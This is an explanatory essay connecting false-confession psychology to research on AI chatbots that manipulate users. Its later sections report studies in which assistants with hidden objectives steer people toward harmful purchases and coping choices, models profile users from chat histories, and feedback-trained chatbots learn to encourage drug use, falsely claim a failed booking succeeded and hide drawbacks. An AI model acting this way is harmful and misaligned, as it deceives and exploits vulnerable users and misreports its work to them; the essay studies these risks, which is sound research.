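The ratio in brackets is the method's diagnosticity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method gets confessions from 80% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent ones, which gives a diagnosticity of 4. If 50 of 100 suspects are guilty, police get 40 true confessions and 10 false ones, so a person who confesses has an 80% chance of being guilty. If only 20 are guilty, the same method produces 16 true confessions and 16 false ones, and the chance of guilt falls to 50%.

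A presumption of guilt can lead to more false confessions by putting extra pressure on innocent people. If it doubles their confession rate to 40% and leaves the rate for guilty people at 80%, a group of 20 guilty and 80 innocent suspects would yield 16 true confessions and 32 false ones, so only a third of those who confess would be guilty.

A first interview does little to separate innocent suspects from guilty ones, because people detect lies with only about 54% accuracy. If 200 of 1,000 people are guilty, and investigators are equally accurate with liars and people telling the truth, they would pick out 108 guilty people and 368 innocent ones for interrogation. That raises the guilty share from 20% to only about 23%. With the original confession rates, the chance that a person who confesses is guilty would rise from 50% to 54%. Real evidence against a suspect can raise that chance much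 further, which is one argument for the proposal by Kassin and colleagues that police should need evidence-based suspicion before interrogating someone.

The same formula explains why contamination matters so much. Suppose that, among people who confess, 90% of the guilty can describe the weapon correctly and 5% of the innocent guess it. A correct description then multiplies the odds of guilt by 18. But if the interrogator has already mentioned the weapon, 90% of the innocent can also describe it. The multiplier falls to 1, so a correct description adds no evidence of guilt.

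We can infer from false-confession research that agreement a chatbot gets through pressure is weak evidence of what the user believes or wants. Suppose one customer in five wants an upgrade, and a shopping assistant pushes it so hard that 80% of those customers accept, along with 20% of the customers who don't want it. Half of the acceptances would then come from people who don't want the upgrade. A company that counted every acceptance as a satisfied customer would make the same mistake as a court that treats every confession as proof of guilt. Similarly, many of the people who kept replying to a companion app after saying goodbye repeated that they were leaving, so their replies didn't show that they wanted to keep talking.

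### Giving an AI system a hidden objective

A police interrogator's goal depends partly on what they believe about the suspect, while an AI system's goal can come from whoever writes its instructions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how a hidden objective affects users' choices by having 233 people discuss either shopping or emotional problems with an assistant built on GPT-4o.

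Each participant worked through three invented situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options out of 10, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

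The researchers prepared three assistants. A neutral one had instructions to act in the user's interest. A second had a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good option. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

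| Assistant | Shopping: harmful shift | Shopping: beneficial shift | Emotional: harmful shift | Emotional: beneficial shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These are percentages of decisions, and the remaining decisions did not change. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two shopping figures, but its results section and detailed tables both give the numbers above. A harmful shift could also be a switch from one harmful option to another, so the figures don't only count people whom the assistant talked out of a good choice.

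A hidden objective more than doubled the rate of harmful shifts for shopping and more than tripled it for emotional problems. The list of tactics made no measurable difference. Each person contributed three decisions, so the simplest statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results, but an analysis that accounted for this showed the same pattern.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But they also instructed their second assistant to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions and to consider the weaknesses associated with the user's personality traits. All three assistants had the results of a short personality test. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a model with a manipulative goal gains little from a list of tactics. GPT-4o had probably learned from many examples of flattery and false urgency in its training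 data.

Kassin's student interrogators also chose harsher questions without being told to. The researchers changed only whether the students expected guilt. But that expectation is a belief about the facts, so a mistaken interrogator might still change course on seeing good evidence. An assistant with a hidden objective is trying to bring about a result, and if it scores points for a harmful choice, such evidence gives it no reason to change course.

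Most participants didn't seem to notice anything wrong. Among those who discussed shopping, 97.5% found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 87% for the assistant with a hidden objective and 79% for the one that also had the list of tactics. When the researchers asked for general impressions, 13% of the people who had shopped with the hidden-objective assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. This rose to 29% when the assistant also had the list, though the groups were too small to rule out chance. Among those who discussed emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so more participants may have had doubts.

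The choices were also hypothetical. Participants played an invented user, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. They may have let the assistant decide more readily than they would have if their own money or friendships were at stake.

### Ten thousand people in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test of a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people and covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented health supplements.

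About a third of participants talked with a model that had a covert goal of moving them towards one side and instructions not to deceive them or invent information. Another third talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. The rest read cards, which also favoured one side.

In the policy studies only, the researchers used another language model to check replies for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, social pressure, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use such cues and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

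A model with no goal was tested only in simulated conversations, where a second model played the user. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for a model with only a covert goal and 64.5% for one with instructions to manipulate. This suggests that the goal caused most of the cues that appeared without instructions to manipulate. However, both models with goals produced more than twice as many cues with simulated users as with human participants, so the simulated users clearly differed from real ones.

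All these percentages depend on the judge's accuracy, which was about 95% on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, where people also disagreed with one another. The large gap between the conditions is more reliable than any single percentage.

The researchers recorded four outcomes. A participant's belief could grow stronger in the direction of the goal, or switch to the side that the model or cards favoured. Participants could also commit in principle, by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, or commit money, by giving up or risking part of a bonus. Participants thought these choices were real, although the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

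The table gives odds ratios relative to reading the cards. The first number in each pair is for the model with only a covert goal, and the second is for the model that was also instructed to use manipulative cues.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stronger belief | 1.39 / 1.46 | 3.53 / 4.76 | 0.73 / 1.04 |
| Flipped belief | 1.83 / 2.10 | 3.05 / 3.44 | 0.79 / 1.42 |
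| Commitment in principle | 1.25 / 1.34 | 1.16 / 1.20 | 1.05 / 1.07 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.38 / 1.52 | 1.02 / 1.16 |

The models had their largest effects in finance. Among people whose first choice already matched the goal, 17% of card readers strengthened that choice substantially, compared with 42% of those who talked with the covert-goal model and 49% of those whose model also had instructions to manipulate. The effects on behaviour were smaller. About 52% of card readers risked part of their bonus on their investment strategy, compared with 60% and 62% in the two chat groups. On policy, both models moved beliefs and got more people to sign a petition, but the increase in donations could have been due to chance.

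In health, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards. Half of the people who talked with it strengthened their existing preference, compared with 58% of card readers (odds ratio 0.73, 95% CI 0.58 to 0.93). Participants found the health chatbots more repetitive and less knowledgeable than those in the other studies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it dull to talk to. The health cards also had an advantage because they presented their arguments as reviews from other users, and they moved people more than the cards in the other two subjects did.

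Instructions to manipulate made a significant difference in only three of the twelve comparisons between the two models. Two of these were in health, where 55% of people flipped their preference after talking with the manipulative model and 41% after talking with the covert-goal model. Sabour's finding that a list of tactics adds little therefore holds for most of these outcomes.

People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt. Belief change was more common when the model disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations were weak and exploratory, and they were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

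The correlations also can't show whether appeals to fear made people harder to persuade. The model might have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, much as Kassin's interrogators pressed hardest on innocent suspects. In that case, the appeals would correlate with failure even if they were somewhat persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to randomize when the model used each cue.

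Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other on only five of the twelve outcomes. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Because these comparisons combined people who had used a chatbot with people who had read cards, they show that the populations responded differently to the tasks as a whole, but not that people in one country are more easily manipulated by AI.

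The two experiments make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Akbulut's team compared a conversation with reading, so part of the effect they found may come from the chance to ask questions, and part from ordinary persuasion by good arguments. Sabour's team compared one conversation with another, and their results with a neutral assistant show that chatting alone doesn't account for the harm. Akbulut's team work for Google DeepMind and tested their own company's model, which gives them an interest in the result, but they published the unfavourable findings in detail.

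### Looking for a hidden objective from outside

In these experiments, the researchers knew which assistants had a hidden aim because they had written the instructions. Someone checking a commercial chatbot would often have only its replies. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models can detect hidden aims from replies alone. The study used two small models to generate thousands of replies, half of them with a hidden aim from one of ten categories, such as covert advertising, false claims of consensus or emotional manipulation.

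When GPT-4.1 knew which category to look for, it missed 12% of the planted aims and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean replies. Without that information, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. Other models made more lopsided errors. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the planted aims, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 66% of the clean replies. The more recent GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer clean replies than GPT-4.1 but missed more of the planted aims.

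These error rates matter more when the planted aim is rare. In one category, replies that refuse or moralise about harmless requests, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases, and 82% of its flags were correct. But half of the replies in that test had the planted aim. If only one reply in 20 had it, then by Bayes' rule just 19% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. A confession is also weaker evidence of guilt when few of the suspects are guilty.

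These were also fairly easy cases. Each was a single reply with an open aim, whereas a real system could spread its influence over a long conversation. Srivastav and colleagues also cite research in which a model behaved well with most people but steered those who seemed vulnerable. Random checks could easily miss this steering.

Better detectors of manipulative language would solve only part of the problem. In Akbulut's policy studies, the model changed minds about as often when 8.8% of its replies contained manipulative cues as when 30.3% did. To find out whether a chatbot is steering its users, an auditor would also have to measure users' views after the conversation and compare them with the views of people who talked to a system without that goal.

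## Which people are most vulnerable

People respond differently to the same pressure. In the sleep experiment, 17 of the 44 rested students signed a false statement about themselves, and the other 27 refused twice. To predict who will give way, psychologists have developed tests of how easily people can be led and searched case files for characteristics that false confessors share.

### Measuring suggestibility and compliance

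Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to go along with leading questions and to change answers after criticism. Gisli Gudjonsson, a psychologist and former detective in Iceland, designed a test for it in the early 1980s. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) describe the procedure in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*.

An examiner reads a short story aloud and asks the person to recall it. About 40 to 50 minutes later, the examiner asks 20 questions about the story. Five are neutral, and 15 suggest something the story doesn't support. For example, if nobody in the story had an umbrella, the examiner might ask whether the woman's umbrella was black or brown. The examiner then tells the person that they have made several mistakes and should try to do better, and asks all 20 questions again.

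The *yield* score is the number of misleading suggestions the person accepts in the first round, from 0 to 15. The *shift* score is the number of answers, out of 20, that the person changes after the criticism. Adding the two gives a total out of 35.

Suppose a respondent accepts 6 misleading suggestions in the first round, so her yield is 6. In the second round, she accepts 4 suggestions that she had rejected, rejects 1 that she had accepted, and changes 2 answers to neutral questions. Her shift is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, since every changed answer counts, even a correction. Her total score is yield plus shift, or 13.

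Yield and shift seem to reflect different weaknesses. According to Kassin and colleagues, yield depends mainly on cognitive factors, while shift is more social and is associated with anxiety and low self-esteem. In Gudjonsson's first study of the test, people who were less confident in their answers tended to have higher yield scores, but confidence was unrelated to shift. Someone with a good memory may therefore resist misleading questions but still change answers when an examiner seems displeased.

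In the 2026 study, 229 Italian adults took the test and filled in two questionnaires about their own memory. One asked how prone they thought they were to remembering things that had never happened, and the other was mainly about forgetting. Those who thought they were more prone to such false memories accepted more misleading suggestions and included more of the false details when they retold the story a week later. Worry about forgetting was related to shift but not to yield, although an earlier study found no relation to either. The researchers left out people with very poor recall of the story or an intellectual disability, so the results may not apply to the people most at risk.

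Compliance means going along with a request without believing what it implies. Gudjonsson measures it with a questionnaire of 20 true-or-false statements, such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured". *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, a study of children aged 10 to 15, cites a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect) between the scores of adults who took the original questionnaire twice, one to three months apart.

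The suggestibility test records how people respond to mild pressure, whereas the compliance scale relies on their own account of how they usually behave. A defendant who wants a court to reject a confession could easily guess which answers on the compliance scale would help. The suggestibility test is probably harder to fake, because its purpose is less obvious.

A disputed Dutch case shows why the difference between suggestibility and compliance matters. In 2006, a mother whose two small children had been stabbed to death confessed after several long interrogations. She soon retracted it, saying she had confessed so that she could attend the children's cremation. The court-appointed experts disagreed about whether to measure her suggestibility. If her explanation was true, she never doubted her memory, and a measure of compliance would have been more relevant.

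### Large effects in the field and small ones in experiments

Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues (2021) pooled the research on both traits in *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions*. They reported the differences between confessors and others in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

In field studies, suspects and prisoners who said they had confessed falsely scored higher than comparison groups, by an average of 1.09 standard deviations on suggestibility and 1.28 on compliance. In computer-crash experiments, students who signed a false confession differed much less from those who refused. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations for suggestibility (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.55) and 0.12 for compliance, which was not significant. If scores follow a bell curve, the average false confessor was more suggestible than about 86% of the comparison group in the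 field studies, but only about 63% in the experiments.

Otgaar and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Healthy university students rarely score very high on either scale, so their scores vary little. Experimenters can apply only mild pressure. The experiments were also few and mostly small. The largest, with 219 students, found an effect of 0.19 for suggestibility. In the field studies, nobody knew for certain that the confessions were false. A guilty person who later regrets confessing may claim to have been easily led.

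The choice of comparison group also matters, as the published results for suggestibility show.

| Alleged false confessors compared with | Number of people | Average total scores | Effect size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspects who denied everything (1984) | 20 | 10.5 and 3.0 | 2.66 |
| Suspects who resisted interrogation (1991) | 40 | 10.9 and 3.9 | 1.98 |
| Suspects who resisted interrogation (1991) | 91 | 12.2 and 4.1 | 1.42 |
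| Other people referred for forensic assessment (1990) | 204 | 11.4 and 8.8 | 0.68 |
| Offenders who were patients (1991) | 114 | 12.2 and 8.6 | 0.67 |
| Other Icelandic inmates and young offenders (1996) | 271 | 9.0 and 9.4 | 0 |

The effect is large only when the comparison group consists of people who withstood questioning and therefore had unusually low scores. Among Icelandic prisoners, those who reported a false confession were no more suggestible than the rest. Weighting the six effects by sample size gives an average of about 0.64 instead of 1.09. Some of the effects also look too high. For instance, the average scores and their spread in the 1990 study imply an effect of about 0.47 rather than 0.68.

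Gudjonsson conducted or co-wrote all five field studies, using scales he had designed. Lawyers are also probably more likely to seek a psychological assessment for a client who seems easily led, which would raise the scores of alleged false confessors. The evidence supports a link between suggestibility and false confession that is closer to moderate than to large. The evidence for compliance comes almost entirely from field studies, among which the Icelandic survey again found the smallest effect, 0.33.

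In theory, suggestibility should matter most for internalised false confessions. People tend to treat a mental image as a memory if it is rich in sights and sounds, so a suspect who repeatedly imagines a crime may come to believe they remember it. The Icelandic survey supports this, since suggestibility was related to internalised false confessions in particular. The laboratory evidence is inconclusive, because only two experiments compared the suggestibility of students who believed their confession with that of students who did not, and they found opposite effects (0.42 and −0.42).

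The suspect's mental vulnerability was the main problem in 24 of 34 British wrongful convictions that rested mainly on a confession. In 19 of those 24, the appeal courts considered high suggestibility or compliance the most important risk factor. But these cases are not independent proof that the scales work, because psychologists' test results may have helped persuade the judges.

### Youth

In 1998, two Chicago boys aged 7 and 8 confessed to a murder. An autopsy then found semen on the victim, which meant that the boys could not have committed the crime. People under 21 make up a much larger share of proven false confessors than of the population.

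By age 15 or 16, adolescents can reason roughly as well as adults on simple tasks in calm surroundings. They do worse when they are upset, under time pressure or dealing with a persuasive adult. They are also more drawn than adults to immediate rewards and worse at controlling impulses. An interrogation therefore puts them in the situation where their judgment is weakest and offers immediate relief, which they find especially hard to refuse.

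Youth is the personal risk factor with the best experimental support. In *Taking responsibility for an act not committed*, Redlich and Goodman (2003) used the computer-crash design with 96 people in three age groups: 12 and 13, 15 and 16, and young adults. They confronted half of each group with false evidence. Both adolescent groups were more likely than the young adults to sign a false confession, especially when they faced the false evidence. More suggestible participants were also more likely to take the blame. This result is not part of Otgaar's average because the paper lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect size.

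A later experiment with the cheating design found a different reason for false confessions. Innocent 14- to 17-year-olds confessed more often than college students did, mainly to protect the person who had really cheated. This agrees with surveys in which young people say they took the blame for a friend or relative. Reducing pressure in the interrogation room would do little to prevent such confessions.

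Adolescents also make less use of their legal protections. In one study, only 13% of detained youths said they had used their right to silence, and 10% said they had asked for a lawyer. When researchers described an interrogation and asked people of different ages for the best choice, older people were less likely to choose confession. The risk continues past 18, contrary to what many people believe, because self-control in emotional situations keeps developing into the early twenties.

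### Disability, illness and trauma

Proven and disputed false confessions come disproportionately from people with intellectual disabilities. They often have trouble understanding their rights, following complicated questions and foreseeing what will happen if they confess. The evidence linking intellectual disability to false confession comes mainly from case files, which can exaggerate the link if lawyers and campaigners look harder at cases in which the suspect is plainly vulnerable.

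Suspects with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may blurt out something incriminating. They also tend to give vague answers such as "don't know", which an investigator may take as evasion. Such answers can be a sign of suggestibility. In Gudjonsson's research, people who answered "I don't know" to a misleading question about a story were more likely to give in later than people who said no or pointed out that the story didn't mention it.

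Autism can make it harder to understand legal rights and to communicate with the investigator. Kassin and colleagues also list fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, which is caused by exposure to alcohol before birth and can make people more open to suggestion and pressure. These conditions often occur together, and people with several usually have greater difficulties than people with one. The evidence comes from clinical studies of people's abilities and from self-reports, not from experiments comparing how often people with and without each condition confess falsely.

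Mental illness is also common among known false confessors, but case files are a poor way to measure its effect. Imprisonment can damage mental health, so a diagnosis made years after a conviction may not describe the suspect whom the police questioned. Researchers in Iceland avoided this problem by assessing suspects and witnesses at a police station. Suspects had more mental health problems than witnesses, and those with more problems were more likely to report a past false confession, though the confessions were unverified.

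Mental illness can lead to false confessions in several ways. David MacKenzie confessed to murdering two elderly women in Britain and then to other crimes he could not have committed. As a test, psychologists got him to confess to a murder they had invented. An appeal court quashed his convictions, partly because these other confessions had destroyed his credibility. Henry Lee Lucas, who confessed to hundreds of murders in Texas, had a pathological need for attention. But people with a mental illness may also have ordinary motives. In one study, 53% of those who reported a false confession said they were protecting the real culprit.

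People who have been through abuse or other painful events tend to score higher on suggestibility and compliance, and report more false confessions. In 2021, Hayley Cleary and colleagues proposed that trauma might contribute to false confessions at three stages. First, a traumatised person may react too strongly or too little to questioning and so seem deceptive. The investigator may then presume guilt and apply pressure. Finally, poor concentration and memory may make it easier for the suspect to absorb details that the investigator reveals. The evidence for the link with trauma is correlational and mostly self-reported, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

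Some vulnerabilities last only hours. In an experiment on exhaustion, students who had stayed awake all night were far more likely to sign a false statement than those who had slept. The evidence for intoxication comes from criminal cases. Heavy drinking can leave a gap in memory, and a suspect who can't recall an evening has no basis for rejecting a detective's account of it, as Gary Gauger found. Confusion after an arrest can have a similar effect. Carole Richardson, one of the "Guildford Four" wrongly convicted of terrorism in England, could not give an alibi without her diary, which made the police suspicious.

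Some groups are more likely to be interrogated, whether or not they are more likely to confess. Black people make up 13.6% of the American population but 53% of the first 3,200 people in the National Registry of Exonerations. Kassin and colleagues find strong evidence that police are more likely to suspect Black people, but little or no research on whether innocent Black suspects are more likely to confess once questioned. People speaking in a second language have a similar disadvantage because listeners are less likely to believe them, and they may also misunderstand the questions.

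### The risk of being innocent

American police must tell suspects in custody that they have the right to remain silent and to have a lawyer. A suspect can *waive* these rights, which means agreeing to talk without using them. Kassin and Norwick (2004), in *Why People Waive Their Miranda Rights*, tested whether innocence affects that decision.

In one study, 72 people took part in a mock crime, in which some committed a theft and others did nothing wrong. A "detective" then asked each participant to sign a waiver. Participants had a reason to avoid a mock prosecution and trial. Among the innocent, 81% signed, compared with 36% of the guilty. Most of the innocent participants who explained their choice said they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

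The detective's manner, whether neutral, sympathetic or openly hostile, made no difference to the waiver rate. Even when he had plainly made up his mind, most innocent people agreed to talk. They seem to have relied on their innocence instead of judging whether this detective would believe them.

This confidence could come from the common belief that people generally get what they deserve. People also overestimate how well others can see what they are thinking and feeling, so an innocent suspect may expect their honesty to be visible. In other experiments, innocent people showed a weaker physical stress response than guilty people when an experimenter first accused them of cheating. They also volunteered more information and offered alibis without worrying that small mistakes might look like lies.

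The difference in waiver rates is probably smaller outside the laboratory. In field studies, at least 80% of real suspects waive their rights. Unless most of them are innocent, many guilty suspects must waive too, perhaps because they want to find out what the police know or think that silence will look bad. The experiment is better evidence of why innocent people talk than of the size of the difference.

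Faith in the justice system can also make it easier to confess falsely. Jeffrey Deskovic spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder before DNA cleared him. He later said he was afraid and told the police what they wanted to hear because he thought it would all be fine in the end.

Unlike the other risk factors, innocence doesn't impair anyone's abilities. In later studies, innocent people waived their rights even when they fully understood them. A screening test for disability or high suggestibility would miss a capable adult who talks because they think they have nothing to fear.

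### Who is most easily swayed by a chatbot

No published study appears to have tested whether Gudjonsson's suggestibility or compliance scale predicts how strongly an AI system influences someone. The robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues most closely resembles the yield part of the suggestibility test, since its chatbot asked misleading questions. But the experiment compared ways of asking them and did not use the scale to predict who would make errors.

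Gorassini, Harris and colleagues (2006), in *Computer assessment of interrogative suggestibility*, made two automated versions of the scale, one of which criticised the person's answers. To test whether scores predict how much an AI influences someone, researchers could give people the ordinary test and later randomly assign them to a neutral chatbot or one with a hidden objective. The neutral chatbot is necessary because suggestible people may change their minds more after any conversation. Researchers could also compare a friendly chatbot with a stern one, as Bain and Baxter (2000), in *Interrogative Suggestibility*, compared two styles of human interviewer.

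We can infer some likely results from what the scales measure. High yield should matter most when a chatbot's question contains a false assumption, and high shift when the chatbot tells a user to reconsider a correct answer. Compliance should matter when a user can end an awkward exchange by agreeing. These predictions could easily be wrong. For example, shift depends partly on anxiety about another person's disapproval, and people may not mind disappointing a chatbot.

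Some direct evidence links trust in AI to vulnerability. In the flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who considered the assistant competent were more likely to be persuaded by its case against the experts. People with more emotional trust, which is closer to feeling comfortable with the assistant, were less likely to be persuaded. The two kinds of trust probably overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The analysis also treated trust as a result of the conversation, so people may have come to see the assistant as competent because it had persuaded them.

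Frequent chatbot users had more of both kinds of trust, as did agreeable and conscientious people. But none of the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and neuroticism) predicted how much people's confidence in the experts changed. People who knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent, but this knowledge did not significantly predict how much they changed their minds, so it can't be relied on as protection.

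Asking people how gullible they are is also a risky way to identify who is vulnerable. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), a study of belief in AI predictions about people's own behaviour, included a questionnaire with statements such as "I'm pretty poor at working out if someone is tricking me." People can answer this accurately only if they have noticed being tricked. Sabour and colleagues had people discuss emotional problems with an AI assistant. Only 8% of those whose assistant was secretly steering them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with about 3% of those with a neutral assistant. Someone who is regularly misled without noticing might honestly report being hard to fool.

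Age had no significant effect in the robbery experiment, but all the participants were adults, so the result is not evidence about 12- to 16-year-olds, who gave in most often in Redlich and Goodman's study. Results can also differ between countries, as Akbulut's team found for India. A test on adults in one country may therefore miss the users most at risk.

Mental illness and loneliness may affect how much harm a chatbot does as well as how easily it changes someone's mind. Two people might accept the same bad advice to withdraw from their friends, but it would probably do more damage to the person with only one friend left. This is an inference, and an experiment that measures only changes in belief could not test it.

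*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites a scale by Yankouskaya and colleagues that distinguishes instrumental from relational dependence on language models. People who rely on a chatbot for work may accept its errors because checking takes time, while those who rely on it for company may go along with it to protect the relationship, much as some young suspects confess to protect a friend. The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots didn't test whether the people who relied on them most were the easiest to mislead.

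## Fitting the pressure to one person's weaknesses

Psychologists can measure how easily a person gives in to pressure, but interrogators rarely have a suspect's test score. They learn the suspect's weaknesses by talking with them, and adjust the pressure as they go. A chatbot can do something similar using months of conversation.

### How interrogators choose an excuse

Police trainers sort the excuses an interrogator can offer by type of crime. The police website Police1 has separate guides to questioning suspects about carjacking and stolen packages, and the carjacking guide divides suspects into those who hurt the victim and those who did not. In *Murder*, Louis Senese, a vice president of the company that sells the Reid technique, recommends shifting the moral blame for a killing onto another person or onto circumstances. He considers offering such excuses the most important of the technique's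 nine steps.

Investigators then fit the excuse to the suspect. *Interrogation Themes* (Senese, 2016) lists five sources for these excuses: the facts of the case, what the suspect said in the first interview, common sense, similar cases and training. In the interview, the investigator asks why someone might do such a thing and when that person would deserve a second chance. A suspect might guess that the culprit was curious, or say that people deserve another chance if they did it only once. The investigator can later offer both ideas back as excuses. An innocent person can answer these questions as easily as a guilty one, and the investigator may then present that person's guess as an account of what they did.

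During the interrogation, the investigator watches the suspect's words, tone and body language to see which excuse gets a good reaction, and develops that one. Senese advises using several excuses and introducing each new one as a further reason for the crime, so that the suspect doesn't notice a change of plan. A serious flaw in this advice is that when an excuse fails because the suspect is innocent, the investigator just moves on to the next one.

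According to the company's *The Fundamental Foundation of the Reid Technique of Interrogation*, these themes mostly reinforce justifications that a guilty suspect already has. An innocent suspect has none, so a well-chosen excuse probably works on them mainly by making the consequences of confessing seem less serious.

Recordings show that interrogations change as they go on. *The dynamic nature of interrogation* (2015) divided recorded interviews with people suspected of serious violent crimes into five-minute intervals. Suspects cooperated more when the interrogator built rapport, and less when the interrogator confronted them or presented evidence. The effect of confrontation lasted up to 15 minutes. Some of these patterns could arise because officers confront suspects who are already uncooperative. The study also measured cooperation, which is not the same as telling the truth.

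Experiments on false confession reveal little about tailoring because they usually apply the same pressure to everyone, as Russano did with a fixed script. It is plausible that an excuse fitted to the person is more dangerous to innocent people than a standard one, but the evidence for this comes from training materials and case files.

### What a system can learn about its user

A user model is whatever a system has stored or inferred about one person and can use to shape its replies. Suppose a woman has just told a chatbot that she is a nurse. The chatbot's memory holds a note from last month that she is getting divorced, and it infers from her messages at three in the morning that she is anxious, a guess she may never see.

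Developers can produce such guesses with a simple instruction. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) had a language model read a conversation and list as many lasting personal attributes of the user as it could, each with a confidence score. Attributes the user stated explicitly scored 0.9 or more, while "very speculative but plausible" guesses scored between 0.1 and 0.29. If a later program drops the scores, these guesses look the same as facts the user stated.

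*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) applied the idea to people's own ChatGPT histories. Its system searched up to 100 of a person's recent conversations for recurring themes and inferred things about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. It also rated how sensitive each inference was.

The largest recent measurement comes from Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected, with consent, the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked the open model Llama 3.3 to infer three facts from the rest.

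The model's guesses scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket on weighted F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses members of a group or wrongly places others in it. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the information about their country and gender.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical topics as male, fluent English as American and modern interests as young. It misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as people from other countries, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A system that relied on these guesses would profile some users accurately but make confident errors about others.

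Personality is harder to infer than country. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the 518 usable personality questionnaires. The highest correlation for any single question was 0.27, which means the ratings accounted for about 7% of the differences between people. The models gave nearly the same ratings when asked again, but that consistency isn't evidence of accuracy. The questionnaire was a rough measure, with only two questions per trait, which probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

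Other results are better but still modest. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for Facebook posts and about 0.25 to 0.40 for other writing. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey trained a model on more than 62,000 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the model predicted traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability with up to 60% accuracy. That would be impressive if the model chose among five equally common categories, but only a little better than guessing if it chose between two.

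A chatbot can also ask questions to learn about a user's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot told to draw out relevant information inferred users' personalities with an average correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people. The Reid interview has a similar advantage over a case file, because the investigator chooses questions for what the answers will reveal.

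None of these traits is a weakness in itself, but conversations about mental health can reveal information that comes closer to one. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that a model could correctly infer up to 15 of 21 attributes, some of them clinical, from a single conversation, though most conversations revealed less. But people who seek help with a mental health problem are often among those a manipulative reply could harm most.

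### Training that singled out susceptible users

A system can find susceptible people without an accurate personality profile, using only a cue in the conversation that tends to accompany the response it is trained to get. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model can learn such a cue without anyone telling it to look for one.

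Companies can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. Williams and colleagues imitated this process, using language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and rarely did anything harmful. After each round of conversations, they adjusted the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and they stopped when the ratings no longer improved.

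At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating. The chatbot learned to exploit this within a few cycles. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through, because the user could not see the error. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful.

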